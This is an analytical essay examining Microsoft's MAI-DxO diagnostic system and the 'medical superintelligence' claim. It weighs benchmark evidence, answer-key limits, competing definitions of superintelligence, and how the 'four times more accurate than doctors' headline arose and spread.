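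Supporters and critics interpret the narrowing lead differently. Brodeur and colleagues stress that the model helped most at triage, where information is scarcest and urgency greatest, while allenlimd sees in the same figures an advantage that disappears once doctors have done their work. Both overlook that, by the time of admission, the notes included the treating team's own assessment and plan, so everyone's score probably rose partly because they could read a colleague's conclusion. The triage figures are a better measure of diagnostic skill, but even they come from two physicians at one hospital.

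Averages may also hide which patients get wrong answers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the paper did not analyse where the model fails. The model's errors might be more common among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, for example, and 76 patients are too few to find out.

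The draft called the model's performance "superhuman" in its title and claimed to find this "in every experiment". The version in Science dropped the word and concluded that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The data support this claim about benchmarks much better than they supported the original claim.

### A machine in the expert's role

A study of the NEJM's experts comes closer to testing depth. At each clinicopathological conference, a physician explains to colleagues how they would reason through the case. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system built to do the same job. Dr. CaBot gives a reasoning model two similar past cases as examples and lets the model search 1.6 million article abstracts. The system then writes a discussion with citations and narrates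 a slide presentation.

Five internists read pairs of discussions from 31 cases, one by CaBot and one by the NEJM's expert, and guessed which was which. They were right 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they tended to mistake CaBot's discussion for the expert's. On a subset of 22 cases, they also rated CaBot higher for its list of diagnoses, justifications, citations and ability to engage learners.

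This is better evidence of depth than anything in Microsoft's comparison, since the NEJM's discussants are experts addressing their peers. But the internists were judging written discussions, and a fluent argument can reach the wrong diagnosis. An internist may also miss an error that a specialist in the field would catch. The study is also not fully independent confirmation, because Buckley, Brodeur and several colleagues worked on both papers.

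Buckley and colleagues also tried CaBot on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. From the referral letter alone, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). For most of these patients, however, the "correct" answer was only the network's leading hypothesis. In the 26 cases the network had diagnosed through its full evaluation, CaBot named the diagnosis in 13. Some letters apparently mentioned the eventual diagnosis already, because the paper reports separately on 26 letters that didn't. CaBot named the diagnosis from eight of those (31%). Finding even eight such diagnoses from a letter is impressive, but the success rate is far below the scores on published cases.

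CaBot's depth also varied by specialty. It answered 79% of image questions correctly in dermatology but only 58% in cardiology and 58% to 67% in radiology. A radiologist's expertise consists largely of reading images, so a system that is weak at reading them does not yet have every specialist's depth.

There is also contrary evidence on text. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard vignettes and found that they did worst at differential diagnosis and better at the final diagnosis and management. A model can evidently name the right disease without first producing a good list of alternatives, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would not reveal this.

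### Physicians who use the same models

Critics of Brodeur and colleagues argue that a model working alone against physicians without AI is no longer the comparison that matters. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that the question has moved from whether a model can get the diagnosis to whether it can "help a clinician make a better decision in a real workflow". Physicians can now consult language models themselves, so beating a physician who doesn't use one shows less each year. (Faisal leads a project to build a rival European medical model, which gives him a stake in the matter.)

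The study largely concedes the point, listing among its limitations that it reflects "only model performance" and calling for research on how people and models work together. King and Nori instead defend the design of Microsoft's 2025 test, saying they withheld all outside help from physicians "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance". That is a reasonable way to find out what physicians can do unaided, but a claim about superintelligence in medicine has to compare the machine with medicine as people practise it, including the tools they use.

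The criticism could help Microsoft's case, because physicians have so far gained surprisingly little from these tools. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on six unreleased vignettes and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict a basic assumption of medical computing, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites experts who argue that keeping physicians in the loop may make decisions worse.

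That conclusion is premature. Many participants in these trials had never used an advanced language model, as BMJ Future Health notes. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, so Xing suspects that the doctors deferred to the model. On the diagnostic vignettes, doctors seem to have disregarded good advice, or they would have scored closer to 92%. Training might correct both problems. McDuff and colleagues did find that physicians became more accurate with a language model's help, according to the evidence review in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*. A fair test today would compare MAI-DxO with physicians trained to use GPT-5 on their own, which neither of Microsoft's reported comparisons does.

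### Suleyman's forecasts

If only engineering and validation remain, it should be possible to estimate how long they will take, and Suleyman has tried several times. When he launched Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025, he claimed a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Launches ‘Humanist’ Superintelligence Team Led by Mustafa Suleyman*. That would mean it arrives by the end of 2028. DonanımHaber's *Microsoft, doktorları geride bırakacak "tıbbi süper zeka" ekibi kurdu* quotes the same forecast.

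Suleyman's later forecasts concern products more than superintelligence. In June 2026 Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, announced that they would build a model specifically for healthcare. "Frontier medical intelligence is around the corner," he said in the Mayo Clinic's announcement. According to FutureParty's *Microsoft And Mayo Clinic Are Building A Medical AI Model*, he said the programme could take "many years" to train, whereas Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports a release planned for 2027. Both could be true if development continues after the first release.

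In October 2026 Suleyman predicted that in 2027 medicine would be on the verge of a breakthrough in using patient records, with models that forecast how an illness will develop. He also expected major deployments that year, which would "change the way care is delivered in a big way", according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), a bdnews24 report. Inc. Russia reports that he expects medical models to improve by an order of magnitude within 24 to 36 months. On a test where the system already scores 83%, a tenfold improvement can only mean a tenfold drop in errors, from 17% to under 2%. The emergency cases couldn't measure such a gain because their answer key contains too many errors.

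These dates rest on what Punto Informatico calls a flywheel, in which a company releases a model, watches where it fails in real use, fixes the faults and releases it again. Suleyman says that models improved at conversation and programming this way, and he expects the same with patient records and support for doctors' decisions. The analogy with programming is weaker than it sounds, because a programmer can often run the code and learn within seconds whether it works, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere. Any fault found in real medical use could also have harmed a patient.

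Microsoft's own scores give little support for rapid improvement either. Working alone, GPT-5 solved almost exactly the same share of the CPC cases in the later study as o3 had in 2025. Small differences between the two studies could hide some progress, and the models may already be near the highest score the benchmark allows. Faisal calls the improvement from one generation of models to the next "unambiguous", but he also thinks that they have saturated these tests, in which case the tests can't show how far the models still are from medical superintelligence.

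### From better diagnosis to better medicine

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "better than each physician at this task" to "on the way to being better at medicine". It assumes that whatever makes a model good at hard diagnoses also makes it good at the rest of medicine, or soon will. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, rejects that assumption for emergency care, which includes physical examination, coordinating a team and taking responsibility for what happens to the patient.

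Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on several tasks, which provides a small test of whether skills improve together. The share of 70 CPC cases with an exact or very close diagnosis rose from 73% with GPT-4 to 89% with o1-preview, and the management score more than doubled. But o1-preview was not significantly better at including cannot-miss diagnoses, and it was only modestly better overall at estimating probabilities. Diagnosis therefore improved along with some other kinds of reasoning but not others, even though every task was in writing and suited to a language model.

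Comparing the system with specialists in their own fields would show how deep its expertise is, and comparing it with physicians skilled in using AI would show whether it adds anything to current practice. To show a step towards superintelligence in medicine as a whole, Microsoft would also need to link diagnostic scores to patients' health. A hospital could randomly assign its doctors to receive advice from MAI-DxO with a stronger or a weaker base model, and then count complications, deaths and unnecessary procedures. If patients did better with the stronger model, a higher SDBench score would be a sign of better care. Otherwise, further gains on the benchmark would be progress in diagnosis alone.

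## Definitions of superintelligence and whether the results meet them

Better diagnostic scores would not by themselves show that a system is superintelligent, even if they led to better health. That depends on the definition of superintelligence, and writers disagree widely about it. The oldest definitions require a machine to surpass people at nearly everything. Microsoft's definition covers only medicine and requires roughly the level of a good specialist.

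### Definitions that require general ability

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good expected the machine to design a better one, which could do the same in turn. A system that diagnosed every disease correctly but couldn't design a computer would not meet his definition.

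In philosophy, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). This is slightly weaker than Good's definition, because the machine may be poor at a few things. It still excludes a chess program, however strong. Bostrom also allows the term to be used for a single domain if the domain is named. His example is an engineering superintelligence, which would vastly outperform the best human minds in engineering. By the same rule, a medical superintelligence would have to do so in medicine.

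*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a typical person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. It also predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. On this account, superhuman scores on some benchmarks are normal for systems well short of superintelligence.

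SDBench can't show that a system meets any of these general definitions, because it tests only one kind of task. GPT-5 can also write software and translate poetry, possibly better than most people, but Microsoft's study didn't measure those abilities.

### A grid of performance and breadth

Instead of setting one threshold, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises their six levels of performance:

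| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid, which gives AlphaFold and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish as examples of superhuman narrow AI. The general version of that level is artificial superintelligence, which the grid lists as not yet achieved.

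Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it, and they concentrate on cognitive tasks. It therefore doesn't count against MAI-DxO that no hospital relies on it or that it can't press on a patient's abdomen. The grid is stricter about whom a system is compared with. Its percentiles refer to skilled adults, who for a rare joint disease are presumably rheumatologists, and a superhuman system would have to outperform every one of them.

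### Definitions written for medicine

King and Nori did not define "medical superintelligence". Four months later, Suleyman (2025) came closer to a definition in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wrote that medical superintelligence will mean "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with highly capable planning and prediction in working clinics. He added that it will make world-class clinical knowledge and treatment available everywhere.

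This definition is broad but doesn't demand much at any single task. It covers all of diagnosis and a good deal of management, but it requires only "expert" performance, two levels below superhuman in the grid of Morris and colleagues. A machine that equalled a good cardiologist in cardiology, a good neurologist in neurology and so on would qualify. In the same post, Suleyman describes superintelligence in general as going far beyond human performance at all tasks. His medical version therefore drops both the requirement to exceed people and the requirement to cover every domain.

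Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about AI in biomedical research, set a much higher standard. Their "biomedical superintelligence" has to generate new biomedical knowledge that survives testing, then use it to make better decisions for patients than the world's leading experts could make with the same information.

They illustrate the difference with an exercise in which two teams of AI agents revisited 20 major decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. In some cases the agents chose better than the companies had. In others they repeated the original mistake, because nobody had yet run the experiment that would have exposed it and better reasoning could not replace that evidence.

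The table applies each definition to Microsoft's results:

| Definition | What it requires | What Microsoft measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Far surpassing any person at every intellectual activity | Diagnosis of written cases | Nearly all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, general sense | Greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains | Diagnosis of written cases | Nearly all domains |
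| Bostrom, applied to medicine | Vastly outperforming the best minds in medicine | A large lead over generalists in diagnosis | The best specialists, and all of management |
| Morris and colleagues, superhuman narrow AI | Outperforming every skilled adult at one task | Higher accuracy than any of 21 generalists in 2025 | Specialists in their own fields |
| Suleyman | Expert-level diagnosis of every kind, with planning and prediction in working clinics | Accuracy and test costs on hard published cases; accuracy on emergency records | Minor complaints, healthy people, planning, prediction and use in a clinic |
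| Reis-Filho and Chang | New, validated knowledge and better decisions than the world's leading experts | Agreement with diagnoses already on record | New knowledge, treatment decisions and leading experts |

MAI-DxO comes closest to meeting the standard for superhuman narrow AI. That is the only one of these standards that a diagnostic benchmark alone could, in principle, show a system has met. Suleyman's standard would take longer to test, but much of what it requires is ordinary clinical competence, which hospitals already know how to assess in people.

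### From the average generalist to the best specialist

Suleyman confuses average with best performance when he writes in his post that human doctors "max out at about 20%". That was the mean in the 2025 study, and the best physician solved 41%. He also puts the pass rate on these cases in the low single digits "even for domain experts", which is hard to believe because specialists should do better on cases in their own field than Microsoft's generalists did.

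MAI-DxO did outscore all 21 physicians, which is more informative than beating their average. To see how much more, suppose that a share *p* of all generalists could beat the system, and treat the 21 as a random sample. The chance that none of them would beat it is

(1 − p)²¹,

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 13%. The ranking by itself therefore supports a place above roughly the 87th percentile of generalists, just short of the "expert" level. To support the 99th percentile in this way, Microsoft would have needed to test about 300 physicians. This calculation ignores the size of the lead. The system solved 84% of the 56 cases, about twice the best physician's rate, so it very probably ranks much higher among generalists who work without references.

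Testing more generalists would not show how the system compares with specialists. Nori and colleagues give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, for which a primary care physician forms some initial hypotheses and an oncologist makes the diagnosis, whereas the generalists tested on SDBench had to do both.

A stronger test would give each case to several specialists in the relevant field, with the same Gatekeeper and their usual references. But it is hard to know which field is relevant before anyone has made the diagnosis. A patient with Erdheim-Chester disease might first see a kidney specialist or a cardiologist, and neither might think of the disease. A system that covers every specialty has an advantage here, which the test could measure by letting the first physician choose whom to consult.

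### What an answer key can show

Even if Microsoft had recruited the best specialists in the world for the comparison, SDBench couldn't show that the system could diagnose a case that clinicians couldn't. Every case in the benchmark has a published diagnosis that clinicians had already reached, so a perfect score would mean that the system matched their diagnosis every time.

If a published diagnosis was mistaken and the system proposed the correct one, the Judge would probably give that answer its lowest mark. The clinicians who established the published diagnoses would score 100% by definition. Comparing the system with them would be unfair, since they had the real patient and often much more time, but it shows that SDBench contains no case in which the system could outperform the whole profession.

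Some simple arithmetic shows how far agreement with the key can differ from being right. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system agrees with the key, *t* the share in which it is actually right, and *e* the share in which the key is wrong. Agreement and correctness can differ only where the key is wrong, so

|t − a| ≤ e.

For the CPC cases, the answer key's error rate *e* is probably small, so the score is close to the system's real accuracy. The key for the emergency records is less reliable, since reviewers corrected 18% of the answers they checked. If the same share of the whole key were seriously wrong, a system with 80% agreement could have a true accuracy anywhere from 62%, if it repeated all of the hospital's mistakes, to 98%, if it corrected them all.

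Microsoft argues that no one person could have solved all these cases. Nori and colleagues also ask whether the system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists.

The reply is correct about individuals. It also shows that the answer-key objection is limited, because a machine can be superhuman without producing any answer that people couldn't reach themselves. A patient person could work out a pocket calculator's answers on paper, but nobody can match its speed. Similarly, a system that reached the right diagnosis more often than any living doctor would be a superhuman diagnostician, even if some doctor had already solved each case.

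But neither the reply nor the physicians' average reveals much about how teams would perform. On average, nearly 14 physicians attempted each case, and about 152 of the 764 diagnoses they gave across all cases were correct. If the correct diagnoses were spread evenly across the cases, at least one physician solved each case, but if they were concentrated in the easier cases, most cases may have gone unsolved. Even if every case was solved by someone, a team would have had to recognise which member was right, so its score could still be low. A proper comparison would let several physicians discuss a case and agree on one answer.

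The answer key is often more than opinion, because a biopsy or a genetic test often confirms a CPC diagnosis, as the BRAF mutation did for the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease. In such cases the key reflects a fact about the patient as well as her doctors' judgement. A machine that predicts the result before seeing the biopsy has shown foresight, but it hasn't shown that it would find the disease when the hospital's own team had missed it.

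Researchers can design a test that allows for this. Reis-Filho and Chang describe work from one of their own groups on invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. The group trained a model with a genetic answer key, the loss of both copies of the CDH1 gene, instead of pathologists' labels. In some tumours the model predicted this loss although the expected mutations were absent. When the researchers investigated these apparent errors, they found that such tumours had an unusually high rate of other changes that can disable the gene, which the answer key didn't include.

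Microsoft could examine MAI-DxO's disagreements with the published diagnoses in the same way. MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, so it missed about 44 of the 304 CPC cases. Most of those answers were probably wrong. But if specialists who didn't know the published diagnosis preferred MAI-DxO's answer in even a few cases, and stored tissue or later records then confirmed it, that would be better evidence of knowledge beyond the experts' than a perfect score. Researchers could also give the system patients whom nobody has diagnosed, record its answers, and wait for test results. CaBot's trial on patients with unexplained illnesses came close to this, but most of the cases lacked confirmed answers.

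### How chess and protein structure differ

In chess, nobody needs to know the best move to find out who plays better. The rules decide who has won. Chess players' ratings follow from results alone: the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where *R* is a player's rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one-half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. The scale has no upper limit, so a program can pass the world champion and keep improving, and its moves can be good even when every grandmaster thinks them bad. A score on SDBench stops at 100%, and a diagnosis that every expert rejects gets no credit.

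Researchers also check predictions of protein structure against an answer key, the atomic positions that laboratories measure. People produced that key, so even a perfect prediction only matches what a laboratory has already found or soon will. AlphaFold still counts as superhuman narrow AI in the grid, so having an answer key can't be enough to disqualify MAI-DxO.

The comparison still favours AlphaFold for two reasons. First, its predictions are scored against physical measurements, whereas a reference diagnosis also depends on how doctors classify diseases and which tests they thought to order. Second, nobody could predict structures that accurately from a protein's sequence by expertise alone, so AlphaFold had no human specialists to beat. Diagnosis does have such specialists, and Microsoft hasn't tested its system against them.

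Reis-Filho and Chang argue that machines progressed faster in some fields than in others because answers in those fields could be checked quickly and objectively. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a program can try many answers and keep the good ones. Protein design benefited from quick laboratory tests and five decades of measured structures. If Reis-Filho and Chang are right, progress on CPC cases is a poor guide to how fast a machine could go beyond existing medical knowledge, because the cases allow instant scoring that isn't possible in a clinic.

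### Whether "medical" names a bounded ability

"Medical superintelligence" suggests a system built for medicine, as AlphaFold was built for proteins. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly describes narrow AI as a system trained for a specific task or family of tasks that excels there but lacks general intelligence. MAI-DxO doesn't fit this description because its base model, which supplied most of its accuracy, is general-purpose, and the medical part consists largely of instructions to play five roles.

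*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether medicine needs its own models. Nature Medicine published a revised version on 12 June 2026, which compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on all three tests.

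Two of the tests were public benchmarks. The team drew 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam from a collection called MedQA, and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created. The third used 100 real questions that clinicians had put to a private version of GPT at NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where the team works. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, was a sixth contestant:

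| System | Mean rating on real questions (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

A reviewer's objections to the first version of the paper led to the third test. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, that version used an OpenAI model to grade answers to an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model came top. The reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and added that general models might have been trained on the public questions. The reviewer also pointed out that the team had used the clinical tools through a web browser but the general models through a programming interface. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with three models from different companies and added the hospital questions, which had never been public. They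 couldn't remove the difference in access because the clinical tools offered no programming interface.

They also removed a sentence that is directly relevant to Microsoft's phrase. The first version suggested that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become "increasingly artificial". The final version says only that scale and general reasoning may matter more than medical tuning for particular tasks.

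Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study and an apology. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product and published the paper after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, who led the work, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the study. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could not be reproduced because the team had released only some of the hospital questions, and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. A rival preprint found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

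OpenEvidence has relied on benchmarks itself, which weakens its complaint about them but doesn't make it wrong. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam. One of the company's examples in the complaint is an answer that HealthBench marked down by 20% for lacking a particular email header, which has little to do with medicine.

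The hospital questions are the study's best evidence, as two outside researchers told Spichak. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but the lead was only about 0.3 points, and the physicians often rated the same answer slightly differently. One of the outside researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thinks fluent writing helped the general models. The detailed ratings fit her explanation, since OpenEvidence did worst on clarity and the systems did not differ significantly in harmful or invented content. The choice of questions may also have helped the general models. Clinicians originally typed the questions into a general-purpose chatbot, so the set may include too few that are better suited to a reference tool.

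A second reviewer noted that a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one on NOHARM, another benchmark, which focuses on safety. The evidence therefore suggests that a general model can perform about as well as a medical product without being built for medicine, but it doesn't show that specialisation is useless. The same reviewer pointed out that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves built on language models, so the dispute is between general language models and adapted ones, neither of which resembles AlphaFold.

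MAI-DxO is a set of medical instructions around a model that can also write software, and different instructions would turn the same model to different work. Its limits come from how Microsoft has set it up, and they could disappear with a change of settings. This weakens one of Suleyman's reasons for preferring the term "medical superintelligence". He argues that a series of superintelligences, each confined to one domain, would be easier to contain and to align with human interests than a single unlimited one. That could be true of a system that can only do medicine.

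### The defence of a domain-specific use

The term "medical superintelligence" is still coherent, because "medical" specifies the domain. Bostrom allows superintelligence to be qualified in this way, Reis-Filho and Chang use a version of the phrase, and Suleyman says he means a "narrower form". The term also names a worthwhile goal, since a system that recognises rare diseases could help patients even if it had no abilities outside medicine.

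Medicine is a much wider domain than chess. It includes dozens of specialties, and tasks as different as reading a scan, choosing a drug and predicting how an illness will develop. Neither "narrow" nor "general" describes it well. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a "broad" category between the two, for systems that reach expert level in a number of skills while keeping some general competence. A machine that surpassed the best specialists throughout medicine would belong in that category, and "medical superintelligence" would be a more informative name for it than "narrow" AI.

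A system's ability can be called "medical" because it was tested in medicine, even if the system can also use it in other fields. People speak of a physician's medical skill in the same way, although it draws on reading, memory and reasoning that the physician also uses elsewhere. Whether the label fits then depends on how much of medicine the tests cover, and Microsoft's tests cover diagnosis from text.

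The defence works only if "superintelligence" keeps its meaning within the named domain. Under Bostrom's definition, naming a domain does not reduce the margin by which a machine must outperform the best people. Suleyman's definition removes that margin, since an "expert level" machine need only match a good specialist. A system that did so in every field would be a major achievement and could help many patients, but "expert" would already be an accurate description of it.

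## Where "four times more accurate than doctors" came from and how it spread

Most news readers first saw Microsoft's result as the claim that its system was "four times more accurate" than doctors. The system's score barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but the physicians' score nearly doubled once Microsoft let them consult references. The ratio therefore depends mostly on which doctors Microsoft tested and under what conditions, details that headlines rarely included.

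### Generalists working from memory

For the 2025 comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, because the CPC cases cover so many kinds of disease that any one specialist would have been outside their own field on most of them. They told the generalists not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The ban on searching kept the generalists from finding the published answers and from seeing the AI-written summaries that some search engines display, which might have given them hints.

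Those are good reasons to keep physicians off the internet, but not to deny them printed textbooks, which can't contain the answer to a case published last month, or colleagues who haven't read the case. The physicians had neither, so that the study could measure what King and Nori call "raw human performance". That argument has some force, because the machine had no references either, and a closed-book exam is a sensible way to compare each side's knowledge and reasoning.

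Critics answer that no doctor practises under exam conditions. Medical Economics (2025) joked that Microsoft's AI was now smarter than doctors, or at least than "doctors who have to answer questions with limited resources". A closed-book rule also suits a language model better than a physician. The model was trained on a great deal of medical writing and can draw on it without looking anything up, whereas physicians learn the common diseases well and rely on references for many rare ones. Nori and colleagues accept much of this. They call their measurement of the physicians a "first-order approximation" and list the help doctors normally have, including colleagues, textbooks, language models and electronic records that contain care guidelines.

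The pace of the exercise may also have lowered the physicians' scores. Microsoft set no time limit, but it asked participants to complete as many cases as they could during the study and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. The average physician completed 36 cases at about 12 minutes each, which took about seven hours. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though with a lot of variation. This makes it plausible that haste led to wrong answers but doesn't prove it, because the more thorough physicians may simply have been better doctors.

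The 2025 conditions come closest to real practice for a doctor in a remote clinic with nobody to call, though even that doctor would usually have a textbook. Nori and colleagues say the gains could matter most in remote and under-resourced settings.

MAI-DxO was also compared with generalists working alone, whereas hospitals give cases like these to teams. That is a better reason to test a team of physicians than the fact that MAI-DxO simulates one. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), a report on the Indian news site ummid.com, describes the system as designed to work like a team of medical specialists. But o3 scored nearly as high without any panel, so simulated teamwork wasn't what beat the physicians.

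### What references changed in 2026

In the later study, generalists with references solved 36.1% of the CPC cases and those without solved about 22%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, access to references raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly two-thirds, and the 2025 rules had lowered the physicians' scores.

The system solved 83.2% of the cases, so giving physicians references closed less than a quarter of the gap. The closed-book rule inflated the ratio, as critics said, but it did not produce the whole lead. Lapid, who covered the study for Reuters, writes that the physicians could use the internet as well as textbooks. If any of them found the published case, the 36% overstates their diagnostic ability.

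Microsoft still didn't test the specialists or teams who would normally solve such cases, as Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico both point out, and the physicians with references worked alone. The CPC comparison therefore measures the system against the doctor who might see the patient first, at a point where that doctor would normally refer the patient to somebody else.

The emergency cases make a fairer comparison because they are close to the physicians' own job. Hospital generalists regularly look after patients who come in through the emergency department. This is the most realistic comparison Microsoft has published, and it gives the smallest ratio.

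### The arithmetic behind "four times"

The reported scores give four different ratios, depending on the cases and on what the physicians could use:

| Comparison | System correct | Physicians correct | Ratio of correct diagnoses | Ratio of missed diagnoses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC cases, 2025, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 65.6 |
| CPC cases, 2026, no references | 83.2% | about 22% | 3.8 | 4.6 | about 61 |
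| CPC cases, 2026, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 47.1 |
| Emergency cases, 2026, with references | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 33.5 |

(Anews gives the second ratio as 3.7, which suggests that the unrounded score was slightly above 22%.)

The ratio is near four only when the physicians work without references. No system could have reached that ratio against physicians with references, because a system's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 100% divided by the physicians' accuracy. If physicians solve 36.1% of the cases, a system that solved every one would be 2.8 times as accurate. On the emergency cases, the limit is 2.1.

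The ratio is also unstable because the physicians' score was so low. If they had scored five points higher in 2025, the ratio would have dropped from 4.3 to 3.4, whereas taking five points off the system's score would have lowered it only to 4.0. The ratio would have been 2.1 against the best of the 21 physicians, who solved 41% of attempted cases.

The choice of cases matters for the same reason. Suppose that a machine and a generalist each solve 90% of ordinary cases, and that on hard cases the machine solves 80% and the generalist 10%. If a share *h* of the cases is hard, the ratio of their accuracies is

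(0.9 − 0.1*h*) / (0.9 − 0.8*h*).

The ratio is 8 when all the cases are hard, 1.7 when half are, and about 1.1 when one in ten is. Only the mix of cases changes, not the ability of the machine or the generalist. A benchmark made up only of cases that generalists rarely solve will therefore produce a very large ratio, even if the two would perform almost identically over an ordinary week in a family practice. Nori and colleagues note that the NEJM chooses its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and that it is "not surprising" that physicians found them hard. Microsoft's results fit this pattern. The system scored only three points lower on the emergency cases than on the CPC cases, but the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.7 because the physicians did better.

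The gap can also be measured by missed diagnoses. With references, the physicians missed 63.9% of the CPC cases and the system missed 16.8%, so the physicians missed 3.8 times as many. On the emergency cases, they missed 53.2% and the system missed 19.7%, a ratio of 2.7. A headline writer could therefore have accurately reported that physicians, even with textbooks, missed nearly four times as many diagnoses as the system on the CPC cases. This may be a more useful figure for patients than accuracy, since a missed diagnosis is what harms them.

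The ratio of missed diagnoses, however, is misleading when both scores are high. A doctor who is right 97% of the time misses three times as many diagnoses as a machine that is right 99% of the time, although their accuracy is almost the same. Either ratio can exaggerate a result, depending on the scores, and a reader who has both percentages can calculate whichever ratio is relevant.

### From "generalist physicians" to "doctors" in 2025

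The most exact version of the claim is in the abstract of the preprint's 1 September 2025 version. Nori and colleagues report 80% accuracy for MAI-DxO there, which they call four times higher than "the 20% average of generalist physicians". The introduction describes the result as "surpassing experienced physicians by 4x on accuracy". The physicians were experienced, but that word tells readers less about them than "generalist" does.

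In the company post of 30 June 2025, King and Nori still called the physicians "experienced" and wrote that the system solved "up to 85%" of the cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than the physicians'. The preprint's fourfold figure comes from a cheaper configuration that solved 80%, while the post's "more than four" comes from the ensemble. Both round to four, so some reporters could pair "four times" with 80% and others with 85%.

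King and Nori never mention in the post that the 21 physicians were generalists. They call the physicians "these experts" when they give the 20% score, and they write that the physicians worked on "the same tasks" as the system, although the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases. They also write that each physician had between 5 and 20 years of experience. According to the preprint, the middle half of the group had between 6 and 24 years, so about a quarter must have had 24 or more. None of these slips changes the result much, and the last one understates the physicians' experience. But a journalist who read only the post would reasonably conclude that experts had solved a fifth of the cases.

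Suleyman went a little further in his interview with Kantrowitz, which CMSWire also published. He described "a whole bunch of expert physicians" who got about one case in five right, and called the orchestrator "four times more accurate". The physicians were generalists who may well have been expert at their own work, but "expert physicians" suggests people with special knowledge of the diseases in the test.

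News reports dropped the adjectives. The Financial Times, as relayed in OODA Loop's *Microsoft unveils AI diagnosis tool in effort to transform medicine*, reported Microsoft's claim that its tool was "four times more successful than human doctors at diagnosing complex ailments". Becker's Hospital Review, summarising WIRED's report of 30 June, wrote "four times better" but accurately limited the comparison to "the human physicians in the study".

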